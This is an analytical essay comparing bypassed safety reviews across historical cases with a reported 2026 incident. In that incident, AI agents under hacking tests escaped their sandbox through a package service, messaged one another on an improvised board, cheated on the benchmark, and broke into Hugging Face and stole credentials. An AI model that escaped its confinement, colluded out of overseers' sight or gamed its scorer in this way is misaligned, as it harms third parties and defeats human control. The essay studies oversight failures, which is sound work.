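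Even a verdict on the merits might not have settled what happened at the DSB. The judge had told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety of AI," according to Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman — Day 4*. The legal question was whether OpenAI had broken its obligations as a charity, and the safety reviews came up mainly as evidence about Altman's honesty.

### GPT-4o and the launch date

OpenAI released another model, GPT-4o, on 13 May 2024. This time reviewers tested the model before the public could use it, but whether they had enough time is disputed.

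OpenAI had recently adopted a testing protocol meant to prevent catastrophic harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post, in a report reprinted by the Sun Journal, that some safety staff had felt pressed to rush the protocol to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Before the tests began, the company had already invited employees to a launch party. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the Post that the tests had taken a single week, which was enough time to complete them but not the best way to work.

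Windows Central reported that OpenAI's spokesperson acknowledged the launch had been stressful for the safety team but said the company had not cut corners. The two accounts are compatible, because a team can run every test on its list in a week and still have no time to repeat a strange result or investigate something the list did not cover. The party invitations matter more than the length of the testing because they suggest that the leaders expected the model to pass. The Fermi reactor's owners had similarly set the date of their ground-breaking ceremony before the Safeguards Committee met.

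A rushed review is still far better than none. The GPT-4o testers could have found and reported a dangerous ability while OpenAI could still delay the launch. The DSB apparently had no such chance before the Indian test. It is unknown whether OpenAI's leaders would have delayed the launch, since the tests are not reported to have found anything that would have required it.

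## OpenAI's model tests and the Hugging Face breach, 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. The Deployment Safety Board had dealt with models meant for users, but the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. It was in *internal deployment*, meaning use inside the company that made it, including in tests.

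OpenAI had two safety oversight bodies. Whether anyone bypassed them depends on what they were required to review and what they knew. Most of the evidence comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. Its admissions are believable because they embarrass the company, but OpenAI decided what to leave out.

### The two review bodies

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of safety leaders from several parts of the company. It oversees the Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety rules. It also assesses what OpenAI's most advanced models can do and whether their safeguards are adequate. The group advises OpenAI's leaders, who make the decisions.

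The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Alger (2024) reported that the board created it in May 2024 to advise on safety and security decisions for all OpenAI projects, and gave it 90 days to examine the company's safeguards. OpenAI describes the committee's role as "independent Board-level oversight".

Both remits, as OpenAI describes them, are broad enough to cover internal tests. A hacking test with the usual protections switched off raises the question of whether the remaining safeguards are adequate. But neither description requires a body to approve a test before it starts, and OpenAI's account of the tests mentions no such approval. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, noted that Europe's rules may not cover the model that OpenAI blames, so outside rules may not have filled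 this gap.

### The signs and the decisions

In the test, called ExploitGym, a model must find a flaw in a piece of software and write code that exploits it to retrieve a hidden answer. The models worked as *agents*, pursuing long tasks on their own with software tools. OpenAI ran them in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access, but the agents could still fetch software packages through an internal service. They exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet and also used the service to leave messages for one another.

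| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no decision |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | The package service had crashed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with tighter controls |
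| 7 July | The leaders handling the incident did not grasp the importance of the message board | Hacking tests resumed |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of internal credentials | Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Credentials that the agents had taken matched those stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and blocked the test entirely |

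The agents' activity in May took place in training runs, and the advice to let an evaluation continue came a month later. Constantin's article merges these two events when it says that OpenAI noticed the escapes in late May and let the evaluation run.

The on-call staff had two weeks' warning before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. Their best defence is that a network scan could have looked like part of the exercise, since a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking. But they had also found that supposedly separate agents were exchanging messages and using the package service to move through the network, neither of which the test was meant to allow.

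The restart on 7 July is harder to defend. By then OpenAI knew that an intruder had taken over one of its servers, and its responders had already linked ExploitGym agents to that server in June. OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found and resumed testing within two days. About a day later, agents reached the internet again through other flaws in the same service. A reviewer could have asked why the agents were attacking the company's systems, and whether tests should resume before anyone knew the answer, though no reviewer could have been expected to find the remaining flaws.

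The test itself partly explains the agents' behavior. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The benchmark's creators say some tasks may be impossible. Agents that could not finish a task honestly kept looking for another way. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

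OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not run it on these tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors for the investigation.

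OpenAI judged its own response slightly differently in two documents it published on the same day. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the accompanying post says that they "should" have.

### What the two bodies knew

OpenAI's published account does not show that either body learned of the signs in May, June or early July. The people known to have seen them were a research or technical team, on-call responders and the leaders who handled the 5 July incident.

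The first dated evidence that either body was involved is from 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the Safety and Security Committee on new controls and their effects. OpenAI has since added to that post, but SecurityBrief Asia also reported the briefings in its coverage of the announcement. On 24 July an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review.

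The Safety Advisory Group first appears on 28 July, when OpenAI promised to take the matter to both bodies after completing its review. In its August report, OpenAI described the two bodies and said that the investigation and repairs had been "subject to review" through its safety governance processes. It did not give any meeting dates or either body's conclusions. This review came after the decisions of 27 June and 7 July had been made.

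None of this shows that either body was bypassed, because OpenAI has described no rule requiring them to examine the tests or the early incidents. Someone could also have briefed them privately, even though no briefing is recorded.

Diane Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy fits the known facts better. The warnings reached computer security staff, who treated them as security problems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first saw even the breach mainly as a security problem. An advisory group of safety leaders might have been more interested in what the agents were trying to do, but the responders may have had no clear instruction to consult it. OpenAI's planned changes support this explanation. They include rules on which behaviour staff must report to others, who may stop a run and who must approve a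 restart, all of which would have been useful in June.

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said on 18 August that it was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, the rules that the advisory group oversees.

### What the agents did to Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took passwords and keys, including some for the company's messaging system. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other models, applications or software packages, according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*.

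Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's security tool raised the alarm on 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and used an account on another, unnamed service. OpenAI counted four such accounts on four services. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

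The agents gained nothing on the test. They were trying to satisfy a check they had read about online, but OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include it. Many had obtained the hidden answer by cheating days earlier.

They also moved quickly. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's system to controlling machines across several clusters. That was too fast for any committee to deliberate usefully once it had begun. Preventing the breach would have required either a review before the tests restarted or someone on duty with clear authority to stop the tests.

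OpenAI shut down the prototype and stopped all training on it by 25 July. It also paused some training of its newer models and moved staff to security work, at what it called "significant cost".

### Employees' earlier warnings

Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The New York Times, whose reporters had seen the messages, reported this on 29 September in an article reprinted by DT Next. The employees said that no extra security measures followed.

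Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He added that it had slowed some AI development and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. (The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, which OpenAI denies infringing.)

The article's opening says that the executives ignored the employees, and *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) called for the company's management to be replaced. "Ignored" is not quite right, because the executives gave a reason, though it was a poor one in this case. The employees had identified the lack of monitoring on tests, which OpenAI later admitted. However, release dates can't fully explain the breach, since the model mainly responsible had no release date.

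Executives can overrule employees without bypassing a review body. Keeping the objection from a body that was supposed to judge whether safeguards were adequate would be a bypass, but the Times's account does not establish whether the advisory group or the committee saw the emails.

According to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, five people told Reuters in November that they had taken security complaints to both OpenAI's executives and its board. The complaints concerned broad access to internal documents, weak checks on software tools and the risk of leaks. The sources also said that researchers often changed internal testing tools without rigorously checking each change for security. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate, restricted systems and regularly checks its internal tools. The Safety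 and Security Committee may have heard some of these complaints through the board, but they were about security in general and not about agents escaping from tests.

### The limits of the outside inquiry

OpenAI invited two outside organisations to examine the agents' behaviour: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days in total at OpenAI. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data.

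METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed no information important to the report's conclusions. The investigation therefore had some value as an independent check. It estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Within four hours, the agents had worked out a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task, and they then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

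OpenAI set the period the inquiry covered. Greenblatt (2026) gave it as 7 to 13 July, while Redwood Research (2026) listed the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. The two are compatible because, according to the report's introduction, as reproduced by beSpacific (2026), the investigators focused "mostly" on the shorter period. Both ranges exclude the signs in late May and the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July.

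The more serious limit was that the investigators had come to study what the models did, not why staff let the run continue on 27 June or restarted the tests on 7 July. OpenAI's other outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, were helping OpenAI's lawyers. So the public account of the staff's decisions still comes mainly from OpenAI.

The evidence about the models was also incomplete. Investigators used AI agents to help analyse a huge volume of logs, and some activity had gone unrecorded, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). The Decoder reported that METR later argued that a thorough investigation must be able to search a model's training data for similar incidents. METR also wanted experiments that remove parts of the data to see how the model's behaviour changes. In November OpenAI announced a trial that would give METR and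 three other groups wider access to its systems.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face inquiry, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation. Wang had helped lead the company's work on *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

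The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They said they had acted within the company's working norms and denied leaking a story about new models whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and set clear rules for work with outside safety groups. They also warned that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak.

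Each of them described a different reason for being dismissed:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR was my job", as quoted by Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.
- Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He said he had never shared the company's intellectual property.
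- Wang said that the reason was her access to an executive's email. She had been given it for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she said, she reported it within minutes.

OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three fired employees "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also released a memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment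 to safety*.

The public evidence can't settle this dispute. The researchers gave specific, firsthand accounts, but they were defending their own conduct. OpenAI has not published the details of the violations, though a company can have proper reasons to keep personnel matters private. Both sides could be partly right. The researchers wrote that the company was developing its policies "in real time" during the investigation, so someone could have broken a rule while believing he was following it.

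Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, it should explain what employees may share. Outside investigators depend on employees to show them where to look, and employees who don't know the rules are less likely to help.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the safety of its tests, Inc. Russia reported. He accuses the company of violating the state's unfair competition law by running dangerous tests without adequate protection and misleading the public about safety. His office argues that the Hugging Face breach was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and chose to run them in a flawed environment, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*.

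OpenAI's own report gives that argument some support. By 5 July the company knew of an attack on its internal systems, and in May agents had used strangers' exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face's website. But OpenAI does not say when its staff learned of the activity on Hugging Face. If they found it only during the later investigation, an attack on an outside company would have been harder to foresee.

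According to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng, which cites NBC News, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times but had made only 27 of these incidents public. The alleged incidents may vary greatly in seriousness.

OpenAI denied that it systematically neglects safety. It pointed to its published report and new monitoring, and said the lawsuit singles out one company for a risk that all major developers face. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems. OpenAI can therefore reasonably object to being sued alone, but that does not explain why it resumed its tests on 7 July. The lawsuit may produce better evidence about that decision, because the state can demand internal documents, including any that show what the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and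 Security Committee knew before the breach.

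## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Outsiders still don't know what OpenAI's two safety bodies had heard before the Hugging Face breach, and several other entries in this comparison are uncertain too.

| Case | Body | What it knew beforehand | Form of bypass | Motive | How the facts came out | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago reactor, 1942 | S-1 Executive Committee; university president | Nothing at first; the committee found out about two weeks before the run | Silence | Speed, secrecy, expected refusal | The committee discovered it; Compton later published a memoir | None |
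| Radiation experiments, 1945–49 | None for the injections; perhaps the Stack Gas Working Group for the Green Run | Unknown | Possible silence (Green Run) | Military secrecy; later, fear of lawsuits | A congressional staff report and requests for records, 1986 | Deceived patients; no proven injury; an estimated 0.04 cancer deaths from the Green Run |
| Fermi reactor permit, 1956 | Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | The substance of the safety finding, not the full text | Attempt to withhold a finding | Wish to keep advice private; perhaps embarrassment | Commissioner Murray told Congress | None known from the withholding |
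| Challenger, 1986 | Senior levels of NASA's launch review | Some past damage, described as acceptable; not Thiokol's objection | Partial information | Schedule; belief that the matter was settled | Accident | 7 deaths |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2016–18 | FAA Aircraft Evaluation Group | That MCAS worked only in a high-speed turn | Partial information, then a false claim about remit | Cost of simulator training | Accident | 346 deaths, partly due to other causes |
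| Google's Dragonfly, 2017–18 | Google's privacy team | The project, but not the use of 265.com searches | Silence about the data | Fear of opposition; commercial secrecy | Leak | None known |
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Deployment Safety Board | Apparently nothing | Silence | Not established | A former OpenAI employee spoke to the press | Some abusive messages |
| OpenAI's hacking tests, 2026 | Safety Advisory Group; Safety and Security Committee | No recorded briefing | None proven | Haste, according to employees' emails | Hugging Face detected the attack | Break-ins and stolen credentials |

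### Patterns and exceptions

Accidents or attacks exposed three of the eight cases, and people who talked to journalists exposed two more. Review should have exposed those five, and only the Dragonfly leak came early enough to prevent much. No lawsuit was the first to reveal a case, but lawsuits later produced some of the best evidence, such as Boeing's statement of facts and Mira Murati's sworn account of GPT-4 Turbo. In Chicago and in the Fermi permit case, officials learned the essential facts before the dangerous work began, but it went ahead both times.

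Reviewers more often had incomplete information than none. NASA's senior managers, the FAA's training group and Google's privacy staff all knew the projects well but lacked one or two important facts. Incomplete information may be worse than none, because the reviewers' approval reassured everyone else. Chicago is the main exception, along with the Indian test if the reports about it are right.

Secrecy only partly explains why these projects bypassed review. The S-1 committee was entitled to know about the reactor, Google's reviewers already worked on Dragonfly, and the Deployment Safety Board belonged to the two companies involved. Secrecy explains more in the radiation cases, though outsiders could review secret tests even then, as they did on the Army's panel at Dugway.

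The harm did not depend on how dishonest people were. Challenger's managers probably believed the joint would hold, but seven people died. Dragonfly's managers went to more trouble to withhold information, if the sources are right, and nobody is known to have been harmed.

### Three causes

Reviewers may lack a fact because someone deliberately withheld it, because secrecy rules barred them from seeing it, or because it didn't reach them through the organisation's structure. Penalties can deter deliberate concealment, but they don't help when a manager didn't realise that reviewers needed the information. Security clearances give reviewers access to a secret project. When the structure is the problem, reviewers need access to the original data, and staff need clear rules on what to report to whom.

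Intent to deceive is clearest at Boeing after 15 November 2016, because the company admitted it, although a jury acquitted the only pilot who stood trial. AEC officials also acted deliberately when they kept reports on the plutonium injections secret to avoid lawsuits. Compton is not known to have lied to anyone, but he kept quiet because he expected a refusal, so Chicago belongs mainly with the deliberate cases.

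In the radiation experiments themselves, secrecy removed reviewers as a side effect. Some doctors did not know what they were injecting. If nobody told the Stack Gas Working Group about the Green Run, the most likely reason is that its members had no "need to know".

Organizational structure best explains what happened in the OpenAI tests, where the warnings went to computer security staff. It also explains Boeing's silence before November 2016. Better reporting lines could have prevented that silence, but they could not have stopped Boeing from deliberately withholding information afterward.

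Challenger is harder to classify. The sociologist Vaughan describes in *Theorizing disaster* (2004) how she set out to study it as a case of misconduct. In the thirteenth month of her research, she examined the three most controversial apparent rule violations and found that each action had followed NASA's rules. For example, the Rogers Commission had taken "waive" to mean "ignore", but at NASA a waiver was a signed document that recorded an extra review. She also found that thick packages of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level of review had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the top level.

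Her finding about waivers is evidence against the charge that managers simply ignored the launch constraint. The layout explanation therefore fits the years of accepted damage well, but Reinartz's silence on the last evening could have been deliberate.

The other three cases also allow two readings:

- **Dragonfly.** If project staff told privacy reviewers that their code involved no user data, as unnamed sources say, they deceived them. But the engineers who collected the 265.com searches may not have known that they needed approval, especially if managers kept the teams apart.
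- **The Indian test.** Microsoft may have thought that a small trial was not a release, or it may have known that the rule applied and gone ahead.
- **The Fermi permit.** The commissioners openly asked for confidentiality, so they hardly deceived anyone. They may have wanted to protect frank advice, to avoid embarrassment, or both.

### The case for bypassing a review

The best argument for bypassing review is a real emergency. If a month's delay might lose a war, waiting for a committee to review an experiment could do more harm than running it carelessly. People on the Chicago project thought they were in such an emergency. A colleague recalled in UChicago News that the physicist Alvin Graves came in unexpectedly one morning because he could not sleep and felt that the Nazis were pushing ahead.

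Reviewers may also be unable to judge the work. In a new field, the few people who understand the hazard may all be on the project, so a review by anyone else would take time and find nothing. Telling more people increases the risk of an irreversible leak.

Finally, some review bodies have a strong incentive to refuse a project whatever its merits, because they take the blame for accidents and get no credit for successes. Compton thought Hutchins was in roughly this position. A refusal from such a body is little evidence of how hazardous the project is.

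The people who evade a rule may also be the most committed to the work. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, argues that dedicated workers will defeat any safety measure that gets in their way, for example by propping open a locked door with a wastebasket. This is a good reason to make reviews quick and sensible, but it doesn't justify evading them.

### When a review is worth the delay

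A review is worth waiting for when:

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance of a serious flaw, *q* is the chance that reviewers catch it and someone fixes it, *L* is the loss if the flaw isn't fixed, and *C* is the loss from waiting. In this made-up example, an outsider and the project's leader consider the same three-week review.

| | Outsider's estimate | Project leader's estimate |
|---|---|---|
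| Chance of a serious flaw (*p*) | 2% | 0.5% |
| Chance that review catches it (*q*) | 50% | 30% |
| Loss (*L*) | $1 billion | $400 million |
| Expected saving (*p* × *q* × *L*) | $10 million | $0.6 million |
| Cost of waiting (*C*) | $6 million | $6 million |

The outsider would wait and the project leader would not, though both may be honest. A team fixes the serious flaws it knows about, so *p* depends mostly on the ones it has missed, and the team has to estimate those with the same understanding that led it to miss them. Thiokol, for example, forecast far too little damage to one joint. The team must also guess how often a stranger would notice what it had overlooked, which it can hardly know.

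The project leader estimates a lower loss because much of it falls on other people, such as airline passengers or Hanford's neighbours. Delay harms the project itself, and that harm is certain and immediate. Norman calls safety and security "risks, not realities", whereas finishing on time is a reality. Projects also invent some of their own deadlines, such as Compton's New Year target or the date of the Fermi ground-breaking.

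Past success is a poor guide to *p*. On the outsider's other figures, the review breaks even when *p* is 1.2%. Suppose that *p* is the chance of disaster on each flight. A spacecraft with a 1.2% risk would have about a 75% chance of completing 24 flights safely, and one with a 4% risk would still have about a 38% chance. Challenger's managers had 24 safe flights behind them, but they could not tell from that record whether the risk was above or below 1.2%.

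The arguments for bypass fit the same calculation. An emergency raises *C*, and reviewers who don't understand the work lower *q*. False alarms that hold up sound projects and the risk of a leak each add an expected loss to the right-hand side. If reviewers are certain to refuse, asking them loses the whole value of the project. Bypass can therefore be right in principle. Reviewers may misjudge the figures too, since they rarely bear the consequences of delay, so the decision should go to someone who is accountable for both accidents and lost time.

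A project leader who can't get a decision in time has a good case for going ahead only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Delay would seriously harm people outside the project, and the project did not set the deadline itself.
2. Nobody who is independent, competent and entitled to know the secret can examine the plan in the time available.
3. The leader would bypass the body even if it were expected to agree.
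4. The leader records the reasons and tells the body as soon as possible, preferably while it can still stop the work.

The third condition matters most when a review body seems bound to refuse. The honest course is then to ask someone with the authority to overrule it to do so openly. If no one has that authority, the system has a serious fault, but the leader still shouldn't correct it in private.

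Chicago comes closest to passing, since the war was real, but it fails the second and third conditions because qualified reviewers were available and Compton was avoiding a refusal. The planners of the Green Run had more than five weeks to consult outsiders. Boeing and Google faced only commercial loss, and nobody has described an emergency that required the Indian test. The Challenger managers spoke to Aldrich that night and could have mentioned the seals. For the Fermi permit, the AEC had time to send Congress the letter. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests an emergency required it to restart its tests on 7 July, whether or not its rules called for a review.

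### Can more checking make things worse?

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra layers of protection can backfire. He was writing about nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when experts were urging Congress to add guards. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces much of his reasoning.

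An added layer of protection can introduce new ways to fail. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) illustrates this with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 10% chance of failing on a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The chance of losing the aircraft is about 2.8% with two engines and about 3.9% with four, because the extra risk of an explosion outweighs the extra protection. Adding a reviewer to a secret project carries a similar risk, because the reviewer might leak the secret.

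People who know that others are checking may check less carefully. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers contributed to the failure, though he offers no direct evidence.

Sagan also argued that protection encourages people to take bigger risks. He thought this explained the Challenger launch better than either schedule pressure or Vaughan's account. In his view, Thiokol's managers changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second O-ring, without considering that cold could stiffen both. This fits their reasoning that night, since they did count on the second ring, but it explains less about why NASA and Thiokol had accepted O-ring damage for years. A team might rely on a review board in the same way and take less care over its own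 work.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan had given a warning but had not shown that more guards make a site less safe. The effect of adding guards depends on how much each new guard weakens the others, and nobody had public data on that. Bunn compared several assumptions, starting with a single guard who is 75% effective. The figures here are the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

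| Guards | Each loses 15 percentage points per added guard (Sagan) | Each loses 15% of current effectiveness | Each loses 5% of current effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Even under Sagan's assumption, a second guard helps. Most of the cases here concern whether to have any informed outside check, so his objection applies less to them than it would to adding a fifth check.

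Experiments on double-checking support part of his argument. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports two experiments in which people searched images for rare targets, as radiologists do in breast cancer screening. In each experiment, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, one after the other. When the second person could not see the first person's marks, neither reduced their effort, and the pairs found more targets than people working alone, though they also raised more false alarms. When the marks were visible, the second person searched for less time, but the pairs still did better than one person. In an earlier study that Cymek cites, two people monitoring a simulated chemical plant at the same time together checked no more than one person alone. Searching images in a laboratory is very different from judging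 a reactor, but the results suggest that reviewers should reach their own view before they see the team's.

Reviewers also need their own information, because those who rely on the same source can miss the same problem. Downer recounts how a software fault in 1996 shut down both the guidance computer on Europe's Ariane 5 rocket and its identical backup. Engineers try to avoid this by giving backups different designs or different measurements. Downer notes that different designs improve safety, but by less than complete independence would. In NASA's four-level launch review, one reviewer with the original flight data might have helped more than another level of review.

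### What eight cases cannot show

Two of the eight cases ended in deaths, but nobody can calculate how often bypasses kill people, because nobody knows how many bypasses there are. The share of known cases that end badly can be much higher than the true rate. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 bypasses end in disaster, a rate of 1%. If the public hears about every disaster but only 2% of the harmless cases, it will know of about 30 bypasses, a third of which ended in disaster. Undetected harm would have the opposite effect, making bypasses look safer than they are.

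Even the true rate would not show how much harm the bypass itself caused. Measuring that would require comparing these projects with equally dangerous ones that went through review, and some of those fail too. For example, the FAA's airworthiness staff knew about the wider use of MCAS and still certified the 737 MAX.

Near misses are just as hard to interpret. A Hudson Institute paper on nuclear forces cites what Sagan called "the catch 22 of close calls". A false alarm that does not lead to a launch may show that the system catches errors, or that it keeps producing errors that could one day get through. Chicago poses the same problem, because the late review may have worked or may have approved a pile that was safe anyway.

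The quality of the evidence also affects which cause seems right. The Rogers Commission could demand NASA's documents, and Vaughan had more than 122,000 pages of them, along with transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. The commission's summary at first convinced her that managers had broken the rules, but the fuller record changed her mind. She also found that signs of damage that looked like obvious warnings afterwards had seemed mixed, weak or routine at the time. No comparable archive is open for Dragonfly or the Indian test, and much of what is known about them comes from people who objected to what they saw. Fuller records might show more confusion and less deceit in both cases, or confirm the worst accounts.

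## Safeguards proposed for AI developers

In the four months after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI changed how it approves training runs, and Anthropic gave outside evaluators office space and laptops. Most of these measures are promises the companies could withdraw, though a few legal duties also apply. Each measure can be judged by whether it would have shown the missing fact in the earlier cases to someone who could stop the work.

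### When a review has to happen

A review rule needs a trigger, a written description of the events that send a decision to the review body. The Deployment Safety Board's trigger was loose enough for Microsoft to argue that a small trial in India was not a release. A trigger tied to release also misses research prototypes, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face damage.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set two levels of dangerous capability. A model rated "High" needed adequate safeguards before deployment, and one rated "Critical" also needed them during development. OpenAI could therefore train and test a model whose hacking ability was rated High before those safeguards were required.

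Internal use can also reveal problems that nobody tested for. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the pre-deployment tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. One approval at the start would not have been enough, so a good trigger for review has to apply again whenever new failures appear. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, according to Daily Sabah.

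OpenAI's newer rules cover internal use. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next. The rule is voluntary and binds only OpenAI, which describes it as already in use. It might not have triggered a review of the July tests, because the prototype was still in the research stage and was not about to advance. OpenAI also promises to judge at every stage whether the protections are good enough, which might have helped.

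The wording also leaves unclear who must review a decision. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, which leaves open who decides whether the group sees them. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), the policy at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had a similar gap. When a model reached an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" had to approve the response, and the policy gave three councils as examples. If a rule doesn't specify which body must approve, the people running a project can pick the one least likely to object. Boeing did something similar when it told one part of the FAA about the change to MCAS but not the other.

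Trials by partners could also escape review, because OpenAI defines external deployment as making a model available "more broadly", which a partner could read as excluding a small trial. It would be safer to require review before the developer or a partner uses an unapproved model on anyone outside the company, a rule that would have covered the Indian test.

### What happens when nobody approves

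A review trigger achieves little if work continues while the review is pending. On the night before Challenger's launch, NASA manager Stanley Reinartz took silence as agreement. The opposite default requires each named reviewer to say yes before a launch can go ahead.

In August 2026, OpenAI made pausing the default response to some security alarms, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its monitoring system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The rule covers training and tests in which the more capable models use software tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run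 those models.

On 19 July, responders took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the hacking tests. This rule would have cut that to roughly an hour. It might not have changed the 27 June decision to let a run continue, because the on-call staff could have called the alert a false alarm once they traced it to a hacking test. For the rule to work, "false alarm" must mean that the agents did nothing forbidden, not just that someone knows which test they came from.

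A technical lock could enforce the same default at release. The servers that run a model would not load a new version until someone outside the project had approved it with a digital signature. A chief executive who wrongly believed that lawyers had excused GPT-4 Turbo from review could not have launched it alone. Microsoft ran the Indian test in its own search engine, so a lock at OpenAI would have worked there only if Microsoft's servers also checked for the signature. Engineers who control the servers can remove a lock, so any change to it would also need a second approval.

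### Safety cases before training continues

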